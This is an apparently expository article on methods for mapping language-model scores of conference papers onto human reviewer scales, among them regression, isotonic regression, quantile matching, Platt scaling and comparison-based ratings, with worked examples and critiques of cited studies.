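*Position: Peer Review Should Be Calibrated via LLM Scoring* (ICML 2026) proposes using a language model to correct human scores. The model reads the strengths and weaknesses in a review and converts them into an *anchor score*. The residual is the reviewer's score minus the anchor. If two reviewers raise similar minor concerns but one gives a 3 and the other a 6, the anchor might be 5 for both, with residuals of −2 and +1. A reviewer whose score has a large residual would be asked to justify or revise it.

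Unlike the older methods, this check can flag a problem in a single review, without knowing how the reviewer scored other papers. It can't resolve real disagreement, because reviewers with opposite opinions will usually write opposite reviews, and each score may fit its review. The proposal limits the model to checking whether scores and reasons match, and leaves judgments and decisions to people. Its estimate of the benefits comes from a simulation on past ICLR reviews, so it doesn't show how reviewers would respond.

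The main objection is that if reviewers move their scores towards a model's anchors, and researchers then test model judges against those scores, they are partly comparing the models with themselves. In Baumann and colleagues' test on 60 ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other, but only 0.26 and 0.12, respectively, with individual human scores. Replacing each human score with an equal mix of that score and GPT-5.1's, on a standardized scale, would raise Claude's correlation from 0.12 to 0.38 without any improvement in Claude's judgment.

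Anchors should cause less distortion than this, since they come from what a human wrote about the paper. They lose this advantage if a model wrote the review. A detection tool labelled 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews as AI-generated, so some of the "human" scores used as the standard may already come from models. Conferences that adopt anchors could keep every reviewer's original score, and researchers could test models only against those scores.

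For ICML 2026, authors with several submissions rank their own papers just after the deadline, and the program committee uses the rankings to look for low-quality reviews. This check doesn't rely on a model and adds information from outside the reviews, but it can't help with papers whose authors submitted only one.

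## Mapping model scores onto the human scale

After choosing which human scores to match, a researcher can use papers with both model and human scores to fit a *map*, a rule that converts a model score into a score on the human scale. The unchanged model then scores new papers, and the map converts those scores.

Some maps use only the two lists of scores and adjust the model's scores so that their distribution resembles the reviewers'. These maps can give a useless model the same score distribution as the reviewers, because they ignore whether the model and the reviewers agreed about any particular paper. Other maps are fitted to pairs of scores for the same papers and predict a paper's human score from its model score.

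The invented example below has 1,000 papers, each with one model score and one human rating.

| Model score | Rated 3 | Rated 5 | Rated 6 | Rated 8 | Papers | Mean human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 55 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 100 | 4.20 |
| 7 | 155 | 175 | 117 | 53 | 500 | 4.93 |
| 8 | 40 | 100 | 118 | 142 | 400 | 6.16 |
| All | 250 | 300 | 250 | 200 | 1,000 | 5.35 |

The model's scores have a mean of 7.3 and a standard deviation of 0.64, compared with 5.35 and 1.71 for the human ratings. The correlation between the model's scores and the human ratings is 0.40, about the same as the 0.405 Huang and Zhou found for direct scoring by GPT-4o-mini on their 232 papers.

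### Constant shift

The simplest map adds the same number to every score. If *m* is a paper's model score and *m̄* and *h̄* are the mean model and human scores, the map is

$$g(m) = m + (\bar h - \bar m)$$

In the example it subtracts 1.95, so 6, 7 and 8 become 4.05, 5.05 and 6.05.

Shifting all of a model's scores by the same amount can remove much of their error. With a basic review prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored the 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers in Qin and colleagues' study an average of 1.46 points above the reviewers' means, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.16. Subtracting 1.46 from every score would reduce the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) from 1.86 to 1.16. A sample of 100 papers would be enough to estimate this shift to within about 0.23 points.

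The shift doesn't correct compression, and it has to be measured again for each conference. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Llama 3.3-70B's inflation was 0.93 points higher on NeurIPS 2022 than on ICLR 2023, so using the NeurIPS correction at ICLR would make its scores too low by the same amount.

Rounding shifted scores can also create ties. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, shift a model's ratings of chatbot conversations, then round them and limit them to the range of the scale. On the ICLR 2025 scale, subtracting 1.95 from model scores of 6 and 7 would give 4.05 and 5.05. Both would round to 5 because the scale has no 4, so the two papers would be tied.

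### Matching mean and spread

A map can also stretch the scores until their standard deviation equals the reviewers'. With *s*<sub>m</sub> and *s*<sub>h</sub> for the standard deviations of the model and human scores,

$$g(m) = \bar h + \frac{s_h}{s_m}(m-\bar m)$$

In the example, each point on the model's scale becomes 2.67 points on the human scale, and model scores of 6, 7 and 8 become 1.88, 4.55 and 7.22. The map needs only the mean and standard deviation of each set of scores, so the model and the reviewers could have scored different papers, as long as the papers came from the same pool.

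Model scores outside the usual range can map to values off the human scale. A score of 5 for a new paper, for example, would become −0.8. The map also magnifies the model's mistakes along with its good judgments, so a paper that the model overrated by one point ends up overrated by 2.67 points.

Qin and colleagues used this map to compare research areas, and they calculated its two constants from the same papers. The converted scores therefore had to match the reviewers' overall mean and spread, and this match doesn't show how well the map works on new papers. Even with the overall means matched, all four models' converted scores for learning theory papers averaged 0.36 to 0.62 points below the reviewers'.

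### Least-squares regression

Regression chooses the straight line with the smallest average squared error. With *r* now standing for the correlation between model and human scores, the line is

$$g(m) = \bar h + r\,\frac{s_h}{s_m}(m-\bar m)$$

This is the previous formula with the slope multiplied by *r*. In the example, 6, 7 and 8 become 3.96, 5.03 and 6.10.

The converted scores have a standard deviation of *r* times *s*<sub>h</sub>, which is 0.68 in the example, against 1.71 for the human ratings. The converted scores vary less because a high model score is only partly due to a paper's quality. An 8 is 1.1 standard deviations above the model's average, but the papers that got an 8 have a mean human rating only 0.5 standard deviations above the reviewers' average. Regression predicts this smaller difference. If the model's scores had no correlation with the reviewers', regression would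 give every paper the average human rating.

Each map's effect on squared error can be calculated from the means, standard deviations and correlation. The last column of the table gives the values of the formulas for GPT-4o-mini, using Huang and Zhou's figures.

| Map | Average squared error | Root-mean-square error, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | (*m̄* − *h̄*)² + *s*<sub>h</sub>² + *s*<sub>m</sub>² − 2*r* *s*<sub>h</sub>*s*<sub>m</sub> | 2.90 |
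| Constant shift | *s*<sub>h</sub>² + *s*<sub>m</sub>² − 2*r* *s*<sub>h</sub>*s*<sub>m</sub> | 1.98 |
| Mean and spread | 2*s*<sub>h</sub>²(1 − *r*) | 2.36 |
| Regression | *s*<sub>h</sub>²(1 − *r*²) | 1.97 |
| Average human score for every paper | *s*<sub>h</sub>² | 2.16 |

When the correlation *r* between model and human scores is below 0.5, rescaling the model's scores to match the mean and spread of the human scores gives larger errors than giving every paper the average human score. For GPT-4o-mini, shifting every score by a constant does almost as well as regression, because the scores were already compressed by about the right amount. Their standard deviation was 0.34 times the reviewers', and the best ratio equals the correlation, which was 0.405. Stretching a weakly correlated model's scores to match the reviewers' spread therefore makes them worse predictions of human scores.

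The drawback of regression is that it produces very few high or low scores when the judge's scores correlate weakly with human reviewers' scores. With a correlation of about 0.2, similar to that of direct scoring on all ICLR 2025 submissions, the converted scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.24, and nearly every paper's score would be within half a point of the average.

Regression needs both a model score and a human score for each paper, and it needs more papers than shifting the scores by a constant does. If the correlation between the two scores is 0.4, 100 papers determine the slope only to within about 45%, and determining it to within 20% takes about 500.

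The map also has to be fitted on scores produced the same way as those it will convert. Across three runs of direct scoring on the full ICLR 2025 pool, Huang and Zhou found an intraclass correlation of 0.417, so more than half of the variation in single scores was noise. Averaging five runs would cut the variance of the scores almost in half and nearly double the correct slope, so a line fitted to single runs would be much too flat for the averages.

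### Isotonic regression

A straight line may not fit. ChatGPT's research quality scores cover a narrower range than experts' scores and have a different average, according to *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025), which warns that the rescaling they need may not be linear. *Isotonic regression* allows any shape that never goes down:

$$g = \arg\min_{g\ \text{non-decreasing}} \sum_i \big(h_i - g(m_i)\big)^2$$

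The method starts with the mean human rating at each model score. If those means rise with the model score, the method uses them as the calibrated scores, so in the example 6, 7 and 8 become 4.20, 4.93 and 6.16. If a higher model score has a lower mean, the method merges the two groups. For instance, if 10 papers with a 6 averaged 5.2 and 50 papers with a 7 averaged 4.8, all 60 would get their joint average of 4.87. The merging repeats until no model score has a lower mean than the score below it.

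Landesberg and Narayan (2025) point out in *Causal Judge Evaluation* that the converted scores always have the same mean as the human scores they were fitted to. Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) used isotonic regression in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* to adjust scores from a panel of three models, with 330 evaluations by medical specialists as the standard.

Isotonic regression compresses scores for the same reason a straight-line fit does, and it creates new ties when it merges groups. It is also unreliable at scores the model rarely gives. With 100 papers instead of 1,000, only about ten in the example would have a model score of 6, and their mean human rating would be uncertain by about 0.9 points either way. Testing the map on the same papers used to fit it would hide this error.

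Neither form of regression can help when a model hardly separates good papers from bad ones, as in Alharbi's test. Both would give clear rejections and clear acceptances nearly the same average score after conversion. Matching mean and spread would stretch the scores to a realistic range, but most of the variation would be noise.

### Quantile matching

*Quantile matching* replaces each model score with the human score at the same percentile. If *F*<sub>M</sub>(*m*) is the share of model scores at or below *m*, and *F*<sub>H</sub> is the same function for human scores, the map is

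$$g(m) = F_H^{-1}\big(F_M(m)\big)$$

where *F*<sub>H</sub><sup>−1</sup>(*p*) is the lowest human score that covers at least a share *p* of the papers.

In the example, 10% of papers have a model score of 6 or less. The lowest 25% of human ratings are 3s, so a 6 becomes a 3. 60% of papers have a model score of 7 or less, but only 55% of human ratings are 5 or less, so a 7 becomes a 6. All papers have a model score of 8 or less, and an 8 stays an 8.

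The converted scores are 10% 3s, 50% 6s and 40% 8s, with a mean of 6.5, whereas the reviewers gave 25% 3s, 30% 5s, 25% 6s and 20% 8s. The distributions differ because the model's scores are tied in three groups, and the map must give every paper in a group the same converted score. For example, it can't convert some of the model's 500 scores of 7 to 3 and others to 5.

Using the top of each group's percentile range also pushes scores up. Wang, Guo and colleagues use the middle of each item's rank instead. Using the middle of the range for each tied group puts the model's 6s, 7s and 8s at the 5th, 35th and 80th percentiles, where the human ratings are 3, 5 and 6. The mean mapped score falls to 5.2, close to the reviewers' 5.35, but no paper is now mapped to an 8.

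Breaking the ties at random reproduces the human shares exactly. Of the papers with a 7, 150 would get a 3, 300 a 5 and 50 a 6, while half of those with an 8 would get a 6 and half an 8. But only chance would determine which papers in each group got the higher scores. It is better to get finer scores before fitting the map, by averaging several runs or by using the probability the model assigns to each possible score. Bradley-Terry and Elo ratings usually have few ties, so quantile matching suits them well. It is also less sensitive to outliers than Huang and Zhou's rescaling of Elo ratings, which depends entirely on the highest- and lowest-rated papers.

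Like matching mean and spread, quantile matching doesn't require model and human scores for the same papers. However, refitting the map to each new batch of papers can hide a real change in quality, because a weak batch will get about as many 8s as a strong one.

Percentile ranks can be useful without being converted to scores on the human scale. *Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (2026) compares ChatGPT's scores for British journal articles with a stand-in for expert scores, because the individual expert scores had been destroyed. It converts both to percentile ranks within each field, since their distributions differ too much to compare raw scores. Ranking within fields removes differences in score levels between fields, including any that reflect real differences in quality.

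### Platt scaling

If the target is the decision rather than the rating, the map should produce a probability of acceptance. *Platt scaling* fits an S-shaped curve with two constants, *A* and *B*:

$$P(\text{accept} \mid m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(Am+B)}}$$

Fitting the curve requires model scores and accept or reject decisions. The fitted constants are the ones that make those decisions most probable. In the example, if a rating of 6 or more counts as acceptance, *A* is 1.14, and the predicted acceptance rates for papers with model scores of 6, 7 and 8 are 15%, 36% and 64%. The actual rates are 20%, 34% and 65%. A decision contains less information than a rating, so fitting to decisions requires more papers. With 100 papers like these, the uncertainty in *A* would be about ±60%.

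The curve has the right shape if the scores of accepted and rejected papers both follow bell curves with the same spread, as *Confidence Calibration for Recommender Systems and Its Applications* (2024) derives. If the spreads differ, the exponent needs an extra term, *am*², with

$$a = \frac{1}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2\sigma_1^2}$$

where σ<sub>0</sub> and σ<sub>1</sub> are the standard deviations for rejected and accepted papers. Platt scaling leaves this term out. More data can't correct a curve of the wrong shape, and *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) constructs a case in which the probabilities stay wrong even with unlimited data.

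The acceptance rate matters too, because the constant *B* depends on it. Suppose half of the papers used to fit the curve were accepted, but the conference accepts 30%. If the curve gives a paper a 70% chance of acceptance, its odds are 7 to 3. Adjusting for the lower acceptance rate multiplies these odds by 3/7, which makes them even, so the paper's real chance is 50%.

Konan, Liu and Liu (2026), in *PaperScorer*, build this adjustment into the map. They trained language models to predict acceptance on equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, then converted the models' outputs with

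$$P(\text{accept}) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\ell}{\tau} + \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\right)$$

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*x*</sup>) is the same S-shaped function as in Platt scaling, ℓ is the logarithm of the model's predicted odds of acceptance, and π is the conference's acceptance rate. The only fitted constant is the *temperature* τ, and a value above 1 makes the predictions less confident. Including the real acceptance rate reduced the calibration error from 0.13 to between 0.02 and 0.03. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results across groups of papers with similar predictions.

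Well-calibrated probabilities can still be uninformative. For example, a forecast that gave every paper the average acceptance rate would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help an area chair decide which papers to accept. After temperature scaling, Konan and colleagues' models and Jev, another model that predicts acceptance, were roughly calibrated on a balanced set of ICLR papers. But Konan and colleagues' models were at least 70% confident about roughly a third of the papers, while Jev was that confident about only 6%.

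### Mean absolute error and earth mover's distance

*Mean absolute error* is the average distance between a paper's converted score and its own human score:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i |g(m_i) - h_i|$$

*Earth mover's distance* compares the two distributions and ignores which paper got which score. It is the average distance that the converted scores would have to move to reproduce the human distribution:

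$$\text{EMD} = \int |F_g(x) - F_H(x)|\,dx$$

where *F*<sub>g</sub>(*x*) and *F*<sub>H</sub>(*x*) are the shares of converted and human scores at or below *x*. With equal numbers of scores, it can be calculated by sorting both lists, pairing the lowest with the lowest and so on, and averaging the differences. It can never exceed the mean absolute error, because sorting finds the pairing with the smallest total distance.

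| Map | 6 becomes | 7 becomes | 8 becomes | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 7 | 8 | 2.08 | 1.95 |
| Constant shift | 4.05 | 5.05 | 6.05 | 1.23 | 0.88 |
| Mean and spread | 1.88 | 4.55 | 7.22 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
| Regression | 3.96 | 5.03 | 6.10 | 1.24 | 0.86 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.20 | 4.93 | 6.16 | 1.25 | 0.88 |
| Quantile matching, top of group | 3 | 6 | 8 | 1.60 | 1.15 |
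| Quantile matching, middle of group | 3 | 5 | 6 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| Quantile matching, random ties | 3 | 3, 5 or 6 | 6 or 8 | 1.46 | 0 |
| A 5 for every paper | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

Mean absolute error and earth mover's distance can favor different maps. Quantile matching with random ties has an earth mover's distance of zero, but its mean absolute error is higher than that of regression, and also higher than that of simply giving every paper a 5. It is therefore a good choice for producing a realistic spread of scores but not for predicting the scores of individual papers.

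Quantile matching from the middle of each group has the lowest mean absolute error here, partly because its scores of 3, 5 and 6 happen to be the median human ratings of the three groups, and medians minimize absolute error. The two regressions minimize squared error instead.

### A comparison of 17 methods

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) compared 17 calibration methods on five datasets, with 30% of the data kept for testing. Four models (GPT-5, Kimi K3, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-30B) scored texts such as chatbot answers and news summaries on a five-point scale. None of the datasets contains research papers, so the results may not apply to them.

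Calibration left the ordering essentially unchanged, with a median rank correlation with human scores of 0.494 both before and after. A map that always rises with the model's score can't change the order. Isotonic regression and quantile matching can merge scores into ties, which may change the correlation slightly. Some of the remaining methods can reverse the order of two items, but the median across all 17 methods didn't change.

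The maps brought the models' scores closer to human reviewers' scores. The table shows the median result for four of the maps, with the change from the raw scores in brackets.

| Map | Mean absolute error | Earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.53 (31% lower) | 0.26 (28% lower) |
| Linear regression | 0.55 (28% lower) | 0.36 (1% lower) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.57 (26% lower) | 0.40 (9% higher) |
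| Platt scaling | 0.62 (20% lower) | 0.41 (11% higher) |

Platt scaling here means fitting the S-shaped curve directly to the human scores, rescaled from 0 to 1. Like isotonic regression, it made individual scores more accurate but made their overall distribution less like that of the human scores. This is expected, because both methods pull scores towards the average.

The ranking of the methods is less certain than it looks in the table. Subasic and colleagues refitted quantile matching after every new example but fitted isotonic regression only once. Their charts show each method at its best point on the test data, which favors quantile matching because it had more points to choose from. However, they report that quantile matching still led when both methods had used all the data.

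Most of the benefit came from a small amount of data. For methods fitted in one go, using all the available data instead of a tenth reduced the mean absolute error by only 4.3%. Methods that learned from one example or batch at a time typically performed 5% to 6% worse after 200 examples than at their best.

The dataset mattered more than the method. Every method did poorly on BiGGen Bench, where the scoring instructions change from item to item. ICLR papers share one set of instructions, which should make the mapping easier, but differences between research areas could still limit how well a single map works.

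Calibration also closed 84% of the gap in mean absolute error between GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-5, averaged over all methods. Differences in raw error between models can therefore reflect how high each model's scores are overall more than how well it judges papers.

### Combining several scores

A map with more than one input can change the ranking, because two papers with the same overall score may differ on the other inputs. Landesberg and Narayan first combine a model's score with the answer's length, then apply isotonic regression to the result. In their experiments on language model outputs, including length improved the ranking.

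Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, combine a model's scores on several criteria, then use quantile matching to put the result on the human scale. Their formula includes the scores, their squares and their pairwise products, so seven criteria would produce 35 terms. To reduce the risk of fitting noise, they use ridge regression, which keeps the weights small.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer applies a simpler version to research papers. As Jiang and Ng, in *Tech Overview* (undated), explain, the system converts a paper to text, searches for related work and writes a review. It then scores the paper on originality, the importance of the question, support for the claims, soundness of the experiments, clarity, value to the community and use of prior work. A linear regression combines the seven sub-scores into one:

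$$g = b_0 + b_1 s_1 + b_2 s_2 + \dots + b_7 s_7$$

where *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>7</sub> are the sub-scores and the *b*s are fitted weights. Jiang and Ng sampled 300 ICLR 2025 submissions and dropped three withdrawn papers that had no human scores. They fitted the weights on 150 papers and tested them on the other 147. The rank correlation between the system's score and one human reviewer's was 0.42, compared with 0.41 between two human reviewers.

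This suggests that the system predicts a reviewer's rating about as well as another reviewer does, which is a modest standard. With a correlation of 0.41 between reviewers, the highest possible correlation with a single reviewer's ratings is √0.41, or about 0.64, and the average of four other reviewers would correlate with them at about 0.55. Jiang and Ng don't report how well a single overall score from the same model predicts ratings, so it is unknown how much combining seven sub-scores helps.

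They call the scores "generally well-calibrated", based on a chart of how many papers at each level of human score got 5.5 or less from the system. The chart shows whether the system separates weak papers from strong ones. To find out whether a 6 from the system matches a 6 from human reviewers, one would group papers by the system's score and check each group's average human score.

A sample of 150 papers is probably enough to fit the weights, since estimating eight constants from it should add only 5% or 6% to the average squared error on new papers. The test set is a greater weakness. With 147 papers, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.28 to 0.54, so the system could be clearly worse or clearly better than a human reviewer. The human figure is also uncertain, since Huang and Zhou's estimate from a much larger ICLR 2025 sample was only 0.327.

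Comparing two judges on the same papers doesn't necessarily remove this uncertainty. When Huang and Zhou compared direct scoring with Elo on 232 papers, the rank correlations differed by 0.012, with a 95% interval from −0.127 to 0.151. If the comparison between the Stanford system and a human reviewer is about as noisy, its difference of 0.01 is uncertain by about 0.17 either way. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.05 would take about 1,800 test papers, or about 16% of the 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions with public scores.

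## Calibrating through examples, comparisons and training

A map converts scores the model has already given, so it can correct their level and spread but rarely their order. Researchers can also change how the model produces its scores by adding material to the prompt, asking for comparisons or training the model on past reviews. These methods could improve the model's judgment, or they could just shift its scores, which a map does with less effort. It therefore matters whether they also improve the order of the papers.

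### Guidelines and past statistics in the prompt

In *AI-Driven Review Systems*, Tyser, Segev and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 review the full text of papers with five prompts, each including one more document than the last. The human reviewers, from ICLR 2023, gave an average recommendation of 5.88.

| Prompt contains | GPT-4's average recommendation |
|---|---|
| Paper and review form | 7.21 |
| + reviewer guide | 7.58 |
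| + codes of ethics and conduct | 7.62 |
| + area chair guidelines | 4.61 |
| + previous year's conference statistics | close to 5.88 |

The area chair guidelines lowered the average model score by three points, to well below the reviewers' average. Only the previous year's statistics brought the model average close to the reviewers', and they also widened the spread of the model scores to about that of the reviewers' scores.

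This doesn't show better judgment, because the statistics give the model a rough average to aim for. A program that drew scores at random from last year's distribution would match the reviewers about as well. With the full prompt, GPT-4 still gave 4 or less to 22 papers that reviewers had scored at 6 or more, and it gave 6 or more to 8 papers that reviewers had scored at 4 or less.

Qin and colleagues later tested a similar series of prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 ICLR 2024 papers and also measured rank correlation. In their area chair guidance, they told the model to choose the lower rating when undecided. The last prompt added past score patterns and an instruction for the model to lower its first rating, usually by about a point.

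| Prompt | Average above reviewers' | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Basic review prompt | 1.46 | 0.377 |
| With area chair guidance | 0.20 | 0.387 |
| With past scores and the instruction to lower ratings | 0.05 | 0.321 |

The area chair guidance reduced the mean absolute error from 1.58 to 0.94 but hardly changed the ranking of the papers. Subtracting 1.46 from every score would have reduced the error about as much, to about 0.93 if the remaining differences are normally distributed.

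The last prompt brought the model's average score closest to the reviewers', but it also produced the least accurate ranking. A prompt can therefore improve the average while making the model worse at telling papers apart. The past scores may not have caused the worse ranking, because the prompt changed several instructions at once.

Giving the model false statistics would be a more direct test. A researcher could tell it that last year's average score was 4, or 7, and see how far its scores move. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) uses a similar method for single papers, supplying a range of scores in the prompt and measuring how closely the model's final score follows them.

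Reviewing instructions can also widen or narrow the spread of scores. *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review* (2026) found that Qwen3-30B-A3B's scores clustered close to the average without guidelines, and looked more like human scores with the official NeurIPS guidelines. The paper concludes that good guidelines make the model evaluate each paper in more detail, but a wider spread alone can't establish that, since random variation would also widen it. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that AgentReview's scores fell mostly between 4 and 6, and suggests that its instructions to reviewers kept it from giving high scores.

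Past statistics also go out of date. Tyser and colleagues note that their documents need updating every year. Even last year's can mislead if the conference changes its scoring scale, as ICLR did for 2026.

### Scored examples

A prompt can include papers with known scores instead of describing the human scale. For their anchor rating, Huang and Zhou gave GPT-4o-mini the three papers most similar to the one being scored, chosen from 100 ICLR 2024 submissions, along with their average human scores. On the 232 test papers, inflation was slightly higher with the examples (2.51 points) than without them (2.13). The rank correlation was lower with the examples (0.369 against 0.422), though this difference could be due to chance.

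They attribute this to the examples covering too little of the scale. To get reliable examples, they used only papers whose reviewers had all given the same score. None of these scored above 8, and only 13 of the 100 scored 8 or below 3. The average score of the three examples in each prompt varied even less, with a standard deviation of 0.93, compared with 2.16 for the test papers' scores. A prompt whose examples scored 3, 5 and 6 gives the model little information about which papers should get a 1 or a 9.

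The narrow range probably isn't the whole explanation. The 100 examples had an average score of 5.14, so a model that used them as reference points should have lowered its average towards 5, but GPT-4o-mini's scores averaged about 7.7. They also had a weak negative correlation (−0.119) with the average score of the examples in the prompt, which suggests that the model made little use of the examples' scores.

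Examples can also be chosen to cover the whole scale. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) includes an article from each of the four levels of its quality scale and varies the articles between runs. It also points out that the model normally gives its score as part of a long report, and that no example report can be the one correct answer because experts would write different reports on the same article.

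### Putting comparisons on a 1 to 10 scale

Pairwise comparisons produce Elo ratings or Bradley-Terry values, which have no connection to a conference's scale. Huang and Zhou convert each Elo rating *R* to a score with

$$g(R) = 1 + 9\,\frac{R-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}$$

where *R*<sub>min</sub> and *R*<sub>max</sub> are the lowest and highest ratings in the pool. The same formula works for Bradley-Terry values.

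The lowest paper always gets a 1 and the highest a 10, however good the judge is. If the judge tossed a coin for every comparison, some papers would still win more often by luck, and the ratings would roughly follow a bell curve. The highest and lowest of 232 values from a bell curve are typically about 5.6 standard deviations apart. Stretching that distance to 9 points gives a standard deviation of 9/5.6, or about 1.6. GPT-4o-mini's Elo scores had a standard deviation of 1.58, so their wide spread is not evidence of good judgment.

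The coin-tossing judge would also inflate scores little, since its scores would average about 5.5, only 0.3 points above the reviewers' average of 5.16. GPT-4o-mini's Elo scores averaged 0.67 points above the reviewers'. The Swiss tournament came close to tossing coins. Its scores were inflated by only 0.04 points and had a standard deviation of 1.67, but their rank correlation with the reviewers' ratings was only 0.08.

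The spread also depends on the size of the pool, because a larger pool has more extreme values. With all 11,513 ICLR 2025 submissions, the coin-tossing judge's scores would have a standard deviation of about 1.2, close to the 1.16 of the reviewers' mean ratings.

If a few ratings lie far from the rest, the formula gives the other papers scores that are close together. With GPT-oss-120B, 75% of the papers had Elo scores between 5.5 and 6.5.

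This stretching removes information from the original Bradley-Terry values, which are further apart when the judge prefers the same papers more consistently. Fitting a regression to papers with human scores is safer, because it pulls the scores towards the average when the judge is poor. Huang and Zhou conclude that Elo's advantage over direct scoring came from where it placed the scores, since the advantage disappeared once each method had a suitable cut-off.

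### Citations of papers chosen by comparison

Comparisons can still help rank papers. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to rank 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions, selected the same number of papers as the conference had accepted, and counted their citations.

| Papers selected by | Average citations |
|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 20.00 |
| Pairwise comparison, with the conference's mix of research areas | 18.97 |
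| The conference | 19.36 |
| Direct scoring | 11.41 |
| Random choice | 8.56 |

For direct scoring, three model reviewers wrote separate reviews, and a fourth model call combined them into a rating from 1 to 10. Most ratings were 6 or 7, so they were of little use for telling the papers apart.

The comparison method's large lead over direct scoring may be partly due to its larger number of model calls. Direct scoring used four calls per paper, or about 29,000 in total, while the comparison method needed around 100,000 before its results began to level off. Averaging more direct scores per paper would have broken some ties and reduced noise, as it did in Huang and Zhou's study.

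The papers selected by the comparisons had about as many citations as those ICLR accepted, but they included only 41.0% of ICLR's accepted papers. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, in which a second committee accepted 48% of the papers the first had accepted. But a random selection would have included 31% of ICLR's accepted papers. Zhang and colleagues' counts give a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of only 0.14.

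GPT-4o mini strongly favored some fields. It selected 56% of the robotics papers and 12% of the learning theory papers, while the conference accepted 32% and 50%. These preferences don't explain much of the citation result, since matching the conference's mix of fields lowered the average by only one citation. The papers the model selected also had less novel topics and came from a narrower group of prestigious institutions.

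### Fitting scores to a human ranking

Human comparisons can also correct a model's scores. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, first turn many people's comparisons into one ranking. They assume that person *u* prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability

$$P_u(i \text{ beats } j)=F\big(\gamma_u(s_i-s_j)\big)$$

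where *s* is an item's quality, *F* is an S-shaped curve and γ<sub>u</sub> measures the person's reliability. The fit therefore gives more weight to people whose choices are consistent.

The second step finds the scores *y* that are closest to the model's scores *m* and follow the human ranking:

$$\hat{s}=\arg\min_{y\ \text{in ranked order}}\sum_i (y_i-m_i)^2$$

This is isotonic regression with the roles reversed, because the order comes from people and the numbers come from the model. Suppose people rank papers A, B, C and D from worst to best, and the model gives them 6, 8, 7 and 9. The scores for B and C are in the wrong order, so both are replaced by their average, 7.5, and the other two stay the same.

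The method can't remove inflation, because averaging scores that are out of order leaves the overall mean unchanged. In the example, the mean is 7.5 before and after. If the model scored every paper two points too high, the corrected scores would still be two points too high on average.

Xie and colleagues tested the method on reading difficulty and on counting dots in images, but not on research papers. In a partly simulated reading-difficulty test with 490 documents, one version had an average squared error of 8.19, compared with 29.00 for the model's scores and 8.66 for the human estimates alone. Most of the improvement over the model's scores came from the human comparisons. The model's scores mattered more in the dot-counting test, where the combined scores had an error of 9.59, compared with 11.75 for the model and 65.16 for the people.

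The ranking has to be reasonably accurate. When Xie and colleagues reversed some of the human comparisons, accuracy declined gradually, then collapsed after about 500 reversals. A conference would also need human comparisons of the papers it wanted to score, so the method would save less reviewing work than one fitted to past papers.

### Training on human scores

Developers can also train the model on past reviews. They give it papers and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it becomes more likely to produce the reviews and scores that humans gave those papers. The model can learn what a conference's reviewers value and the usual level and spread of their scores.

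DeepReview, which has 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions, is trained to analyze a paper, retrieve related literature and reason from the evidence before giving its scores. *ReviewRL* (2025) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and training strengthens the ones that earn a high reward. Its rewards depend on the numerical score. The test set has 472 ICLR 2025 papers spread almost evenly over the rating scale, so the results aren't directly comparable with those on an ordinary set of submissions.

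Training on reviews can make a small model competitive with much larger ones. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with human reviewers on 1,000 ICLR and NeurIPS papers from 2021 to 2025. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and suits ordered ratings. On ICLR papers, alpha was 0.32 for OpenReviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on reviews, and 0.14 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 reached 0.36 without special training, and alpha among the human reviewers themselves was 0.34. OpenReviewer may have seen some of the test papers' reviews in training, which would inflate its result.

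### Training on comparisons

Zheng and colleagues argue that a model trained on scores learns scoring patterns specific to particular conferences and years. They instead trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to compare papers using only their titles and abstracts.

They paired some papers by similar topic and others at random. The mean review scores in a pair had to differ by at least 1.5 points, because reviewer noise can easily reverse a smaller gap. If the noise is similar to that at ICLR 2025, the difference between two papers' mean ratings has a standard error of about 0.95 points.

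The model first learned from short explanations, written by a much larger model, of why one paper was better than another. It then practiced through reinforcement learning, giving eight answers for each pair of papers and earning 5 points for each correct one. The training signal for each answer is its reward minus the average reward of the eight. If six answers are correct, the average is 3.75, so each correct answer gets a signal of +1.25 and each wrong one gets −3.75. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every signal is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

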